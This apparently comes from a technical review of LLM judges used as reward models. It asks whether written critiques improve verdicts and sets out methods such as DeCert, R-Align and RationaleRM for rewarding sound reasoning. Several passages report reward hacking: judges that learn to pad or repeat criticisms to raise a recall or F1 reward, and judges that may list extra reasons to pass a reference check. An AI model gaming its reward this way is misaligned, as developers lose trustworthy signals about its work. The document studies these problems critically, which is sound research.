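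Training can encourage the habit if the critiques come from a model that already knew the right verdict. Con-J's hinted pairs have this weakness, and Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, tested a related method. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge in several ways on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general comparisons. They then tested each judge on unseen pairs from UltraFeedback and on RewardBench, which lies outside the training distribution:

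| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing critiques | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| SFT on its own correct judgements | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| DPO on its own correct and wrong judgements | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 73 to 74 | 78.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct judgements improved neither test score, much as in Con-J. DPO on correct and wrong judgements improved both. On familiar data, though, it did no better than training on the verdict alone. Its 3-point lead on RewardBench may come from majority voting, because each judge that wrote critiques was scored on the majority verdict of 32 judgements per pair. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so with a single judgement the DPO judge would have scored about 78, close to the judge that gave only verdicts.

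The benefit of critiques was clearer when the judges were trained on reasoning problems. Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. DPO raised accuracy on unseen pairs from that dataset from 68.8% to 90.2%, slightly below the scalar reward models' accuracy of about 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning section, the DPO judge scored 87.2%, the untrained judge 76.6% and the verdict-only judge 70.8%, while the scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss did worse than chance. Voting added about 5 points here, too little to explain the 16-point gap between the DPO and verdict-only judges. As in Con-J's experiment with planted patterns, critiques helped most when the test differed from the training data.

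Another version learnt by supervised fine-tuning on critiques written with the correct verdict already known. It matched the DPO judge on unseen pairs from both training datasets, but scored below even the untrained judge on RewardBench. One would expect this if the model had learnt to recognise the likely winner from patterns in the training data and then argue for it. On unfamiliar questions, it would still write an argument, even though those patterns no longer identified the better answer.

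Mahan and colleagues suggest instead that the critiques were unlike those the model would write by itself, so on new questions it produced a kind of reasoning it had not trained on. A further experiment supports this explanation. They trained the model on judgements that GPT-4 wrote without being told the correct verdict, keeping only those that reached it, and the model's score still fell, to 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6% on RewardBench. However, this judge did badly even on familiar data, where the judge trained on critiques written for a known verdict had done well. Giving GPT-4 the verdict may therefore have caused some of the earlier damage, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

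More training on the model's own judgements repaired the damage from GPT-4's critiques. After two further rounds, the judge scored 71.7% on UltraFeedback and 78.3% on RewardBench, better than a judge trained on its own judgements from the start. This is encouraging for RISE-Judge's approach, which also starts with a teacher's critiques and then moves to the model's own, although RISE-Judge uses DPO in the later stage and these rounds used supervised fine-tuning.

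A judge trained with hints can still work on new data. Ye and colleagues trained a public version of Con-J on the Skywork preference collection, and it scored 79.6% on RewardBench's hard chat section, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. Con-J learns by DPO from a hinted critique for each verdict, so the model can't identify the right judgement just from the presence of a one-sided argument. Hints may therefore be safer in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning.

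### One early mistake can settle the verdict

A false statement early in a critique becomes part of the text from which the judge predicts its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, suggest that this explains why some judges work better when they give the verdict before the reasoning. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against one written criterion at a time, and the results served as the reward for training two small models.

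When the judge was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, giving the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint best trained model in all eight comparisons. In one of them, the trained model scored 0.346 on scientific questions, compared with 0.302 when the critique came first. With a stronger judge of 20 billion parameters, giving the verdict first did so in only four of eight comparisons. This fits the idea that weak judges write bad critiques, which then lead to wrong verdicts.

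But a critique that follows the verdict can't have helped the judge reach it. Putting the verdict first also made critiques and verdicts agree more often, as one would expect if critiques are written to justify a decision already made. The judges also became more lenient, accepting more answers that met the criterion and more that failed it. Checking a single criterion resembles the yes-or-no questions on which SFR-Judge gained little from critiques, so the result may not apply to comparisons that require more checking.

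*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, found that when judges supplied the reward for training, those that reasoned produced better models than those that didn't. This required the judge to have learnt from the reasoning of the stronger judge used to measure success, and to be allowed to reason at length.

Even a sound critique can discard useful uncertainty. A judge that marks answers from 1 to 9 gives each mark some probability, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely these probabilities spread. With marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation for GPT-4o on RewardBench was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 after one. The spread narrowed because the mark reflected only the one line of reasoning in the critique.

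Their remedy is to skip the critique and take the probability-weighted average of the marks instead of the single most probable mark. When Llama-3.1-8B marked each answer separately on RewardBench, skipping the critique raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most probable mark. Across four judges, the average worked better without critiques in 30 of 40 cases that involved marks.

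The same change made small models worse when they had to name the better answer directly. Prometheus 2, which had trained on written judgements, fell from 69.7% to 48.8%. The results for marks also seem to conflict with SFR-Judge, whose marks got worse without critiques. However, Wang and colleagues used the mark that SFR-Judge wrote, not an average, and measured its correlation with reference marks. Wang, Zhang and Choi only required the better answer to get the higher mark, which is easier.

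If the judge must write a critique before its verdict, sampling several judgements makes the result less dependent on a single critique that starts badly. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, majority voting added 1.6 to 4.9 points but required 32 critiques instead of one.

### Missing verdicts and longer outputs

A verdict is also more likely to be cut off or unreadable when it follows a long critique. Three of the judges tested by Laddha and colleagues always reason before answering. A 10-token limit would have cut them off before any verdict, so the study tested them only with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Even that limit did not guarantee a readable verdict from the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B gave one 98.1% of the time when it answered at once and 95.3% when it reasoned first, while Llama-3.2-1B improved from 94.0% to 97.4% when it reasoned first. Most of the larger judges were above 99%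 either way.

A larger model doesn't necessarily follow the required format better. Wang and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B, a chat model without judge training, did worse than the much smaller Mistral-7B on many tasks, partly because it often ignored the format. Training on judgements with a fixed ending largely fixes this, and rejecting outputs with no verdict, as Con-J does, can also help. But Ye and colleagues limited the sampled judgements to 512 tokens, so a sound critique that ran past the limit would have counted as a bad one. This teaches the judge to finish within the limit, but may discourage careful checking.

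Finally, reasoning before the verdict takes more computation. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Qwen3-4B used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it on a set of safety comparisons, and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions. Wang and colleagues consider the extra time negligible when a judge labels data for later training, but not when it chooses between answers while someone is waiting. In that case, SFR-Judge can give its verdict without a critique.

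Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose a router, a small model that reads the question and both answers and decides whether the judge should reason. On data like the router's training set, this used roughly half as much computation as reasoning every time and was at least as accurate. On the three benchmarks, which the router had not trained on, it also did better than choosing at random when to reason. For a judge like SFR-Judge, whose comparisons are almost as accurate without critiques, writing critiques only when someone will read them may be simpler than using a router.

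## Do the critiques improve along with the verdicts?

People who use a critique to check a verdict or to improve an answer need more than a correct verdict. The critique should make true claims, cover the issue that decides the comparison, and give reasons that support the verdict. Sun and colleagues call these properties soundness, coverage and decision support.

A critique can have some of these properties and lack others. In the ravioli example, a critique that discussed only clarity and HTML tags could have been entirely accurate and still missed the extra bold word. On the question about dividing 2004 by 12, the fully trained RISE-Judge found the decisive error but also called a false equation correct.

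Correct verdicts often come with poor critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a trained judge with 7 billion parameters. The mismatch was rare when models solved mathematics problems, whose answers are much harder to guess than the better of two responses.

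### Con-J's critiques during training

Ye and colleagues tested whether a judge's critiques improve as it trains. They saved five versions of Con-J, trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgements, and had GPT-4o score each version's critiques from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with the verdict.

As the judge trained on more pairs, its verdicts became more accurate and its critiques more correct, but the critiques became less consistent with the verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect that this is because preference data supervises only the verdict. The critiques improve, but the judge's ability to pick the better answer improves faster, so it increasingly reaches verdicts that its critiques don't justify.

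In one of their examples, the critique fails in all three ways. Soldiers building a 2,000-metre line complete 350 metres a day for three days, and the task is to work out how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. Answer 1 subtracts 1,050 from 2,000, gets 1,400 instead of 950, and concludes 700 metres. Answer 2 correctly gives 475. Con-J's critique calls the first answer "straightforward and accurate" and the second a slightly simplified expression with a correct result. The critique makes a false claim, misses the subtraction error and, if anything, favours answer 1. Con-J still picks answer 2, so its judgement would count as correct under outcome-only supervision.

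The example also suggests that the verdict doesn't depend entirely on the critique. Con-J writes the verdict last but can still use the two answers, and something in them apparently outweighed the critique it had just written.

However, GPT-4o's marks are a rough measure. The consistency scale measures whether the "emotional tone" of the reasons matches the verdict, so a critique can get full marks by praising the winner for something irrelevant. GPT-4o also marked the verdict and the critique in the same reply, so a right verdict may have raised the critique's mark, which would make correctness appear to rise with accuracy.

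Two other published examples show how unreliable the correctness marks can be. In one, Con-J chose between two titles for a paper on comprehensive rural revitalisation. Its critique credited the chosen title with broader applicability, more depth and a smoother style, but pointed to nothing specific in either title. GPT-4o gave the critique 5 out of 5. In the other, Con-J compared two answers to a question about which date falls 30 days before 12 August 2021. It preferred 13 July, citing that answer's detailed explanation and correct subtraction. 13 July is correct, but the dataset labelled 12 July as the better answer, and GPT-4o gave the critique 2 out of 5.

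Ye and colleagues excluded questions on which GPT-4o's verdict conflicted with the label, since these might be too hard for it. This filter can't remove mistakes that GPT-4o and the label share. It may also have removed much of the data, since GPT-4o, when used as a judge, agreed with the labels on only 55.6% of the creative writing pairs.

In a second test, Ye and colleagues measured whether the critiques were useful by giving them to the original chat model, without Con-J's training, and asking it to judge the same answers. Critiques from stronger versions of Con-J made the chat model's verdicts more accurate. But a critique usually reveals Con-J's verdict, so the chat model might have copied better verdicts without using the arguments. Giving it only the verdicts, as a control, would separate the two effects.

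Critiques from GPT-4o helped the weak judge about as much as those from the best version of Con-J, although GPT-4o's verdicts were less accurate on all three of Con-J's datasets. If the weak judge had only been copying verdicts, Con-J's critiques should have helped more. Either GPT-4o's arguments were better, or Con-J's verdicts were harder to guess from its critiques, as the falling consistency would suggest.

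### SFR-Judge and MetaCritique

Wang and colleagues assessed SFR-Judge's critiques with MetaCritique, a method introduced by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*. MetaCritique splits a critique into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. GPT-4 does the splitting and writes a reference answer and a reference critique for comparison. It then produces two measures:

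$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true units in the judge's critique}}{\text{all units in the judge's critique}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference units that the judge's critique contains or implies}}{\text{all units in the reference critique}}$$

Precision measures whether the claims in a critique are true, and recall is meant to measure coverage. F1 is their harmonic mean, calculated for each critique and then averaged. None of these measures directly tests whether the reasons support the verdict.

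| Source of critiques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge, 70 billion parameters | 93.1 | 70.5 | 77.6 |
| SFR-Judge, 12 billion | 89.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| SFR-Judge, 8 billion | 83.0 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70 billion | 77.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

The self-taught evaluator, another trained judge, shows that accuracy and critique quality can diverge. It scored 90.0 on RewardBench, close to the 12-billion-parameter SFR-Judge's 90.3, but its F1 score on MetaCritique was 11 points lower. Wang and colleagues think this is because it was trained only to compare pairs of answers. In MetaCritique, the judge assesses whether a single answer is correct, so SFR-Judge's scores there may not reflect the quality of the critiques it writes when comparing two answers.

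The human critiques in the table have higher precision than those of the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge, and their F1 is low because their recall is low. In the dataset used to develop MetaCritique, human critiques contained 3.3 units on average, compared with 7.0 for the GPT-4 references and 8.1 for critiques by other models. Someone who identifies the decisive error and stops there will miss many of the reference's points, so the table does not show that SFR-Judge writes better critiques than people.

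A judge also scores higher on recall when it notices the same things as GPT-4. A minor remark in the reference counts as much as the decisive error, and a sound objection that GPT-4 didn't make adds nothing to recall. Auto-J had the highest recall in the table and the lowest precision. Wang and colleagues attribute its high recall to its having learnt from GPT-4's judgements. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with creative tasks, where no reference could list every valid suggestion.

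The precision scores are better evidence of quality. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the claims in the largest model's critiques to be true. This shows that a judge trained with DPO can write mostly factual critiques, but the models that SFR-Judge started from might have done so already, and there are no scores for them.

### Accurate judges with the wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons directly with people's. The project, RationaleRM, uses the written explanations HelpSteer3's annotators gave for their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into atomic reasons, dropping vague or repeated remarks and resolving conflicts between annotators. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven human reasons.

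Each judge must list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model matches this list against the human one, and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully expressed). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't earn credit several times. The final measure, rationale consistency, is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

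where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $S_k$ is the total score of the best set of matches for comparison $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons. This is a measure of coverage, with human annotators in the role that GPT-4 has in MetaCritique.

One comparison concerns advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred answer B. They noted that answer A never named the product, exceeded the limit and used unsuitable hashtags, and that B left out the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but the larger model, o3, gave three of the annotators' four points and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that mentioned the limit, without checking whether either answer kept to it.

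The same contrast appeared across the benchmark. Among 19 leading models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave substantially fewer of the reasons that humans gave. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well one annotator's reasons would match another's, especially since the human lists combine points from several people.

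Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the judge intends to deceive.

### Rewarding only the verdict

RationaleRM also tested what happens to a judge's reasons during training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models as judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several judgements and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. One version received a reward whenever its verdict was right. The other's reward also depended on its reasons:

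| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

When the judge was rewarded only for its verdict, its reasons became less like the human ones. It replaced specific evidence, such as the location of an error, with general statements that one answer was more detailed or that the code had a logical error. During training, both versions of the judge earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline.

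The remedy multiplies two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, which is higher when reasons that match human ones come early in the list. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. Its score for reasons is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.42$$

If the fourth and fifth matched instead, the score would be only 0.16. Since the two rewards are multiplied, a judge gets no reward for good reasons followed by a wrong verdict, or for a correct verdict with no matching reasons. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

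The combined reward also produced more accurate judges. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on JudgeBench and 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 75.7% and 84.9% for the version rewarded only for verdicts.

Wang and colleagues then used each judge separately to train a language model and tested the results on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests. On creative writing, the model scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% after training with the other judge. On the remaining prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. If the model received only rewards based on the judge's verdicts, better reasons can't have helped it directly. Learning to give good reasons probably made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

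These results may differ from Con-J's because the two studies measure different properties. Con-J's critiques became more correct, although its training also depended mainly on verdicts. The statement "Answer B is more detailed" may be true, which would raise a correctness score, but still match none of the human reasons. Con-J also uses a different training method, DPO.

Sun and colleagues' October 2026 judges are the closest test of the two-stage recipe. The untrained model had an average precision of 0.206 on RationaleRM's benchmark. Training raised this slightly, to 0.221, without pairs that rank one critique above another when both reach the same verdict, and to 0.262 with those pairs. Two-stage training therefore does not necessarily make critiques worse. However, critique quality still influenced which judgements went into the data for the 0.221 version, so a recipe that sorts by verdict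 alone, like RISE-Judge's, might do less well.

### How reliable are these measures?

All these scores depend on a language model as the grader, and graders do much better with narrow questions than with broad ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared graders on 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or unsound. The results were:

| Grader | Asked directly whether the critique is sound | Comparing its main points with a human critique |
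|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. GPT-4o mini did worse than guessing when asked directly, which could happen if most critiques were unsound and it approved nearly all of them. Con-J's correctness scores also came from asking a broad question like this, though the model asked was the stronger GPT-4o.

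MetaCritique's results also suggest that GPT-4 evaluates critiques better when it answers narrow questions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 85% to 89% of individual units, about as often as another person did. For critiques written by models, MetaCritique's F1 correlated at 0.89 with scores calculated from human labels, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 gave each critique a single mark from 1 to 7. However, the human labellers judged units that GPT-4 had extracted, and used its reference critiques to assess recall. The high correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 can judge these units much as people do, but not that it extracted the right units or wrote good reference critiques.

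RationaleRM avoids that problem by using human reasons. Its scores also hardly depend on which model does the matching, as two graders gave almost identical results ($R^2 = 0.983$). It can still undervalue a critique that finds a real error the annotators missed. Sun and colleagues pointed out in October 2026 that a critique can also resemble the reference and still rely on unsupported claims.

A measure can also become less reliable once a judge trains on it. When *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewarded recall of human criticisms, the judge learnt to produce too many criticisms. Its reward rose but its benchmark results got worse. A reward based on F1 worked better at first, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same criticism.

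Even a perfect score for truth, coverage and support would not show why the judge chose its verdict. When o3-mini praised the emoji in the advertisements for Tips, it may have chosen B because of them, or it may have responded to the missing product name and explained its choice badly. To investigate this with their trained judges, Sun and colleagues changed important details in answers and checked whether the critiques changed too. They found that the critiques usually did, but caution that this doesn't establish how the judge reached its decision.

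## How can training reward finding the real error?

Outcome-only supervision treats two judgements with the same correct verdict as equally good, even if one identifies the decisive error and the other only praises the winner's layout. RISE-Judge therefore produces no DPO pair from a case where every attempt reaches the right verdict, however much the critiques differ.

Several methods from 2026 grade the critique as well as the verdict. DeCert, which Sun and colleagues used for their October 2026 judges, checks the critique against the two answers. Others compare the critique with a stronger model's explanation or with human critiques, or check the judge's decision on each criterion separately.

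### How DeCert scores a critique

DeCert (decision-certificate supervision) changes which judgements the two-stage recipe trains on but keeps the usual SFT and DPO losses. It needs preference labels but no reference explanations.

For each pair of answers, DeCert starts with eight sampled judgements in a fixed format. The judge goes through weighted criteria, which for a science question are correctness (0.40), instruction following (0.25), completeness (0.20) and clarity (0.15). For each criterion, it writes down what it observed in answers A and B, then names a winner or a tie. After covering all the criteria, it gives an overall verdict.

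DeCert then splits the critique into individual claims, records which claims depend on which others, and gives the critique three scores from 0 to 1.

Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. No claim can score higher than any claim it depends on, so one invented fact lowers the score of every conclusion drawn from it. Each criterion gets the score of its lowest-scoring claim, and the overall score is the weighted geometric mean of the criterion scores. A criterion with no claims counts as fully sound, so a nearly empty critique could get a perfect score.

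Coverage guards against that. GPT-4o-mini is given the question, answers and criteria, but not the judgement. It lists up to six issues that should affect the decision and assigns each a weight. DeCert matches each issue to at most one claim, so one vague complaint can't cover several issues. Coverage is the weighted share of issues that the critique addresses, with less credit for unsound claims.

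Decision support measures whether the conclusions that pass these checks are enough to justify the verdict. A criterion that favours the verdict adds its weight, one that opposes it subtracts its weight, and a tie adds nothing. A criterion that the critique leaves open counts as if it opposed the verdict. If the total is $B$, the score is $(1+B)/2$. Suppose the judge shows that answer A is better on correctness and instruction following, and doesn't discuss completeness or clarity. Then

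$$B = 0.40 + 0.25 - 0.20 - 0.15 = 0.30$$

and the score is 0.65. If the judge shows only that answer B's result is wrong, the score is 0.40, although a wrong result would usually settle a science question. Adding a supported tie on each of the other three criteria would raise it to 0.70. This formula favours critiques that go through every criterion, so it may encourage some of the template-filling seen in the ravioli judgement.

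The quality of the critique is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$Q = (S_{\text{soundness}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

A zero on any of the three makes $Q$ zero. To rank the eight judgements, DeCert combines $Q$ with the verdict:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judgement with a wrong verdict can score at most 0.33, and one with a correct verdict scores at least 0.67, so correct verdicts always rank higher.

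The best judgements become examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the eight judgements include both right and wrong verdicts, the highest- and lowest-ranked ones form a DPO pair. If all eight are right, the best and worst critiques form a pair, provided their $Q$ scores differ by more than 0.25. DeCert discards cases where all eight are wrong.

Unlike ordinary error-detection pairs, pairs whose two responses give the same verdict put the whole training signal on the critique, because the verdict part of DPO's log-probability ratio is zero.

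### Two critiques of a light-travel problem

In one of DeCert's same-verdict pairs, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A divides the distance by 3.00 × 10⁸ metres per second, converts the result to hours and gets 6.62. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying when it converts the speed of light to metres per hour, and gives a travel time of about 5 minutes. Both judgements correctly choose A.

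In the rejected judgement, the judge marks "about 5 minutes" as correct and prefers A largely for its presentation and its use of the standard rounded speed of light. In the chosen judgement, the judge identifies the error in B's conversion and gives it as the main reason for preferring A.

| Critique | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
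| Rejected | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The combined scores differ by 0.493, well above the threshold. Under outcome-only supervision, either judgement could have become an example to imitate.

The chosen critique gets full marks for coverage but misses two errors in answer B. Dividing the speed of light by 3,600 gives about 83,000, but B has 83 billion. At 83 billion metres per hour, the journey would take 86 hours, not 5 minutes. The judge quotes B's figure without correcting it.

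### Do the extra pairs help?

Llama-3.1-8B reached a position-consistent accuracy of 52.9% on RM-Bench when its training data included same-verdict pairs, and 46.7% when it did not. On JudgeBench, the figures were 42.6% and 39.1%. The JudgeBench gain amounts to only about 12 test pairs, and Llama's scores on the reasoning and mathematics questions fell slightly. The RM-Bench gain is larger and is based on many more comparisons.

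Some of the gain from the roughly 3,000 same-verdict pairs could come from having more data. Leaving them out removes more than a third of the DPO data, and Sun and colleagues report no version that replaces them with the same number of ordinary pairs.

Two other results suggest that the number of pairs isn't the whole explanation. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 left fewer same-verdict pairs but increased the RM-Bench score from 51.9% to 52.9%. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which lets two good scores make up for a zero, lowered the score to 43.0%, below the 46.7% without same-verdict pairs. Poorly chosen pairs can evidently make the judge worse, and the benefit depends heavily on how DeCert combines the scores.

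The critiques improved too. Conclusions that don't follow from the reasons given fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and claims about correctness with no concrete evidence fell from 35.0% to 25.1%. Sun and colleagues don't name the baseline when they discuss these figures. If it is the untrained model, ordinary two-stage training could account for part of the improvement.

DeCert also improved results on the test with edited answers, which used 1,000 pairs. Llama updated its assessment of the changed issue 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11.1% of the time, down from 34.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the update rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%, and the rate of repeating outdated claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. A judge that had only memorised a style of explanation would be unlikely to improve like this.

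### How well do the scores detect flaws?

Sun and colleagues also planted flaws in 2,000 judgements and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05:

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Missing key issues | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Reversed verdict | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

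Each score mainly detects the flaw it was designed for, which supports using all three. Omissions are the hardest to detect, and the combined score misses about a third of them. The combined score also raises false alarms: it fell by more than 0.05 in 16.5% of cases where the edit only added a genuine strength of the losing answer, and in 20.5% of cases where the edit added true but irrelevant details.

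This test is more lenient than the training procedure, because a drop of 0.06 counts as detection but a same-verdict pair needs a gap of more than 0.25. The ordinary average detected each flaw 2 to 5 percentage points less often than the geometric mean. That seems a small difference to explain a 10-point gap on RM-Bench, so chance variation between training runs may have contributed.

Coverage has another weakness: the list of issues may omit the error that people consider decisive, so a critique could identify that error and get no credit for it. In 500 cases where people had listed the important issues, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of those issues, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o found 30%, although a larger share of the issues it listed matched.

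DeCert scores the judgements once, before training, so the judge can't keep searching for critiques that fool the scorer, as it could in reinforcement learning. But the judge will still learn any bias that recurs across the pairs, such as a preference for covering every criterion. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the reliability and biases of the models that produce them. They also note that they tested only two 8-billion-parameter models, and only on pairwise comparisons.

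### Comparing the critique with a reference explanation

Another approach is to give the training system a good explanation and check whether the judge's critique agrees with it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *R-Align* to reduce what they call spurious correctness, where the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. The judge prefers the more sympathetic answer but gives the bulleted list as its reason.

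R-Align needs a reference explanation for every training pair. Gemini 3 Pro writes most of these explanations after being told which answer is better. For HelpSteer3, it merges the human annotators' comments instead. During training, a second model, the meta-judge, picks out the deciding factors in the reference and checks whether the judge's critique identifies them. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its critique passes this check, and 0 otherwise.

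Lai and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning with this reward and with a reward for the verdict alone. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose critiques did not match the reference:

| Judge | Accuracy | Mismatched critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% |
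| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the larger judge more accurate but worsened its critiques, while the smaller judge's critiques changed little. R-Align improved both judges' critiques but raised accuracy only slightly more than the verdict-only reward did.

When a judge provides the reward for training another model, the quality of its critiques matters as well as the accuracy of its verdicts. RRM-32B, an earlier judge, is about as accurate on HelpSteer3 as the untrained Qwen3-14B, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had mismatched critiques. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the model trained with RRM-32B got worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

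They also compared about seven judges by how well a model performed after training with each one. Performance correlated strongly (0.95) with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which the judge had both the right verdict and a matching critique, but only weakly (0.37) with the judge's accuracy. The sample is small, though, and six of the judges are versions of two Qwen3 models.

R-Align can penalise a good critique that gives different reasons from the reference. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models mostly agree with the references. For example, GPT-5 with thinking gave mismatched critiques for only 11.7% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the matches in that test, and its own critiques had the lowest mismatch rate, 5.6%. The measure may therefore favour Gemini's way of explaining verdicts.

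A judge might also game the check by listing many possible reasons, since the meta-judge looks for the reference's deciding factors and has no stated penalty for extra reasons. The references can also be wrong, since Gemini 3 Pro usually has the verdict when it writes them, as in Con-J's hinted pairs.

### Learning from human critiques

Human critiques avoid the last problem but are expensive to collect. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* presents RM-NLHF, a method that needs them for only part of its data. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the judge's critique and the human one, then calculates an F1 score for their overlap. A judgement with a correct verdict earns a bonus if this score is above 0.5. For pairs without a human critique, another model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus.

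Using the bonus only where human critiques exist is simpler but did worse than rewarding the verdict alone on all the data. MetaRM must also keep learning as the judge trains, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed MetaRM became steadily less accurate.

With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter judge improved on all seven benchmarks. Its scores average 63.4%, although the printed average is 64.8%. The judge rewarded only for verdicts averaged 61.6%, so the gain is about 1.9 percentage points rather than the 3.2 calculated from the printed averages.

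The critiques also became more specific. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge, and used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. But a varied vocabulary doesn't prove that the criticisms are true, and a judge can exploit the reward by adding or repeating criticisms.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in human critiques. They use 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference. A model learns from the human critiques to write up to five key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The score is

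$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched points, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the judge had left out the incorrect point, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67, so a false claim costs more than an omission. A correct verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$, and a wrong one earns nothing.

The key points also help when all eight of the judge's attempts are wrong. The judge then revises one attempt using the key points and their labels, without being told the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt in the training data. DeCert and RISE-Judge get no training data from such cases.

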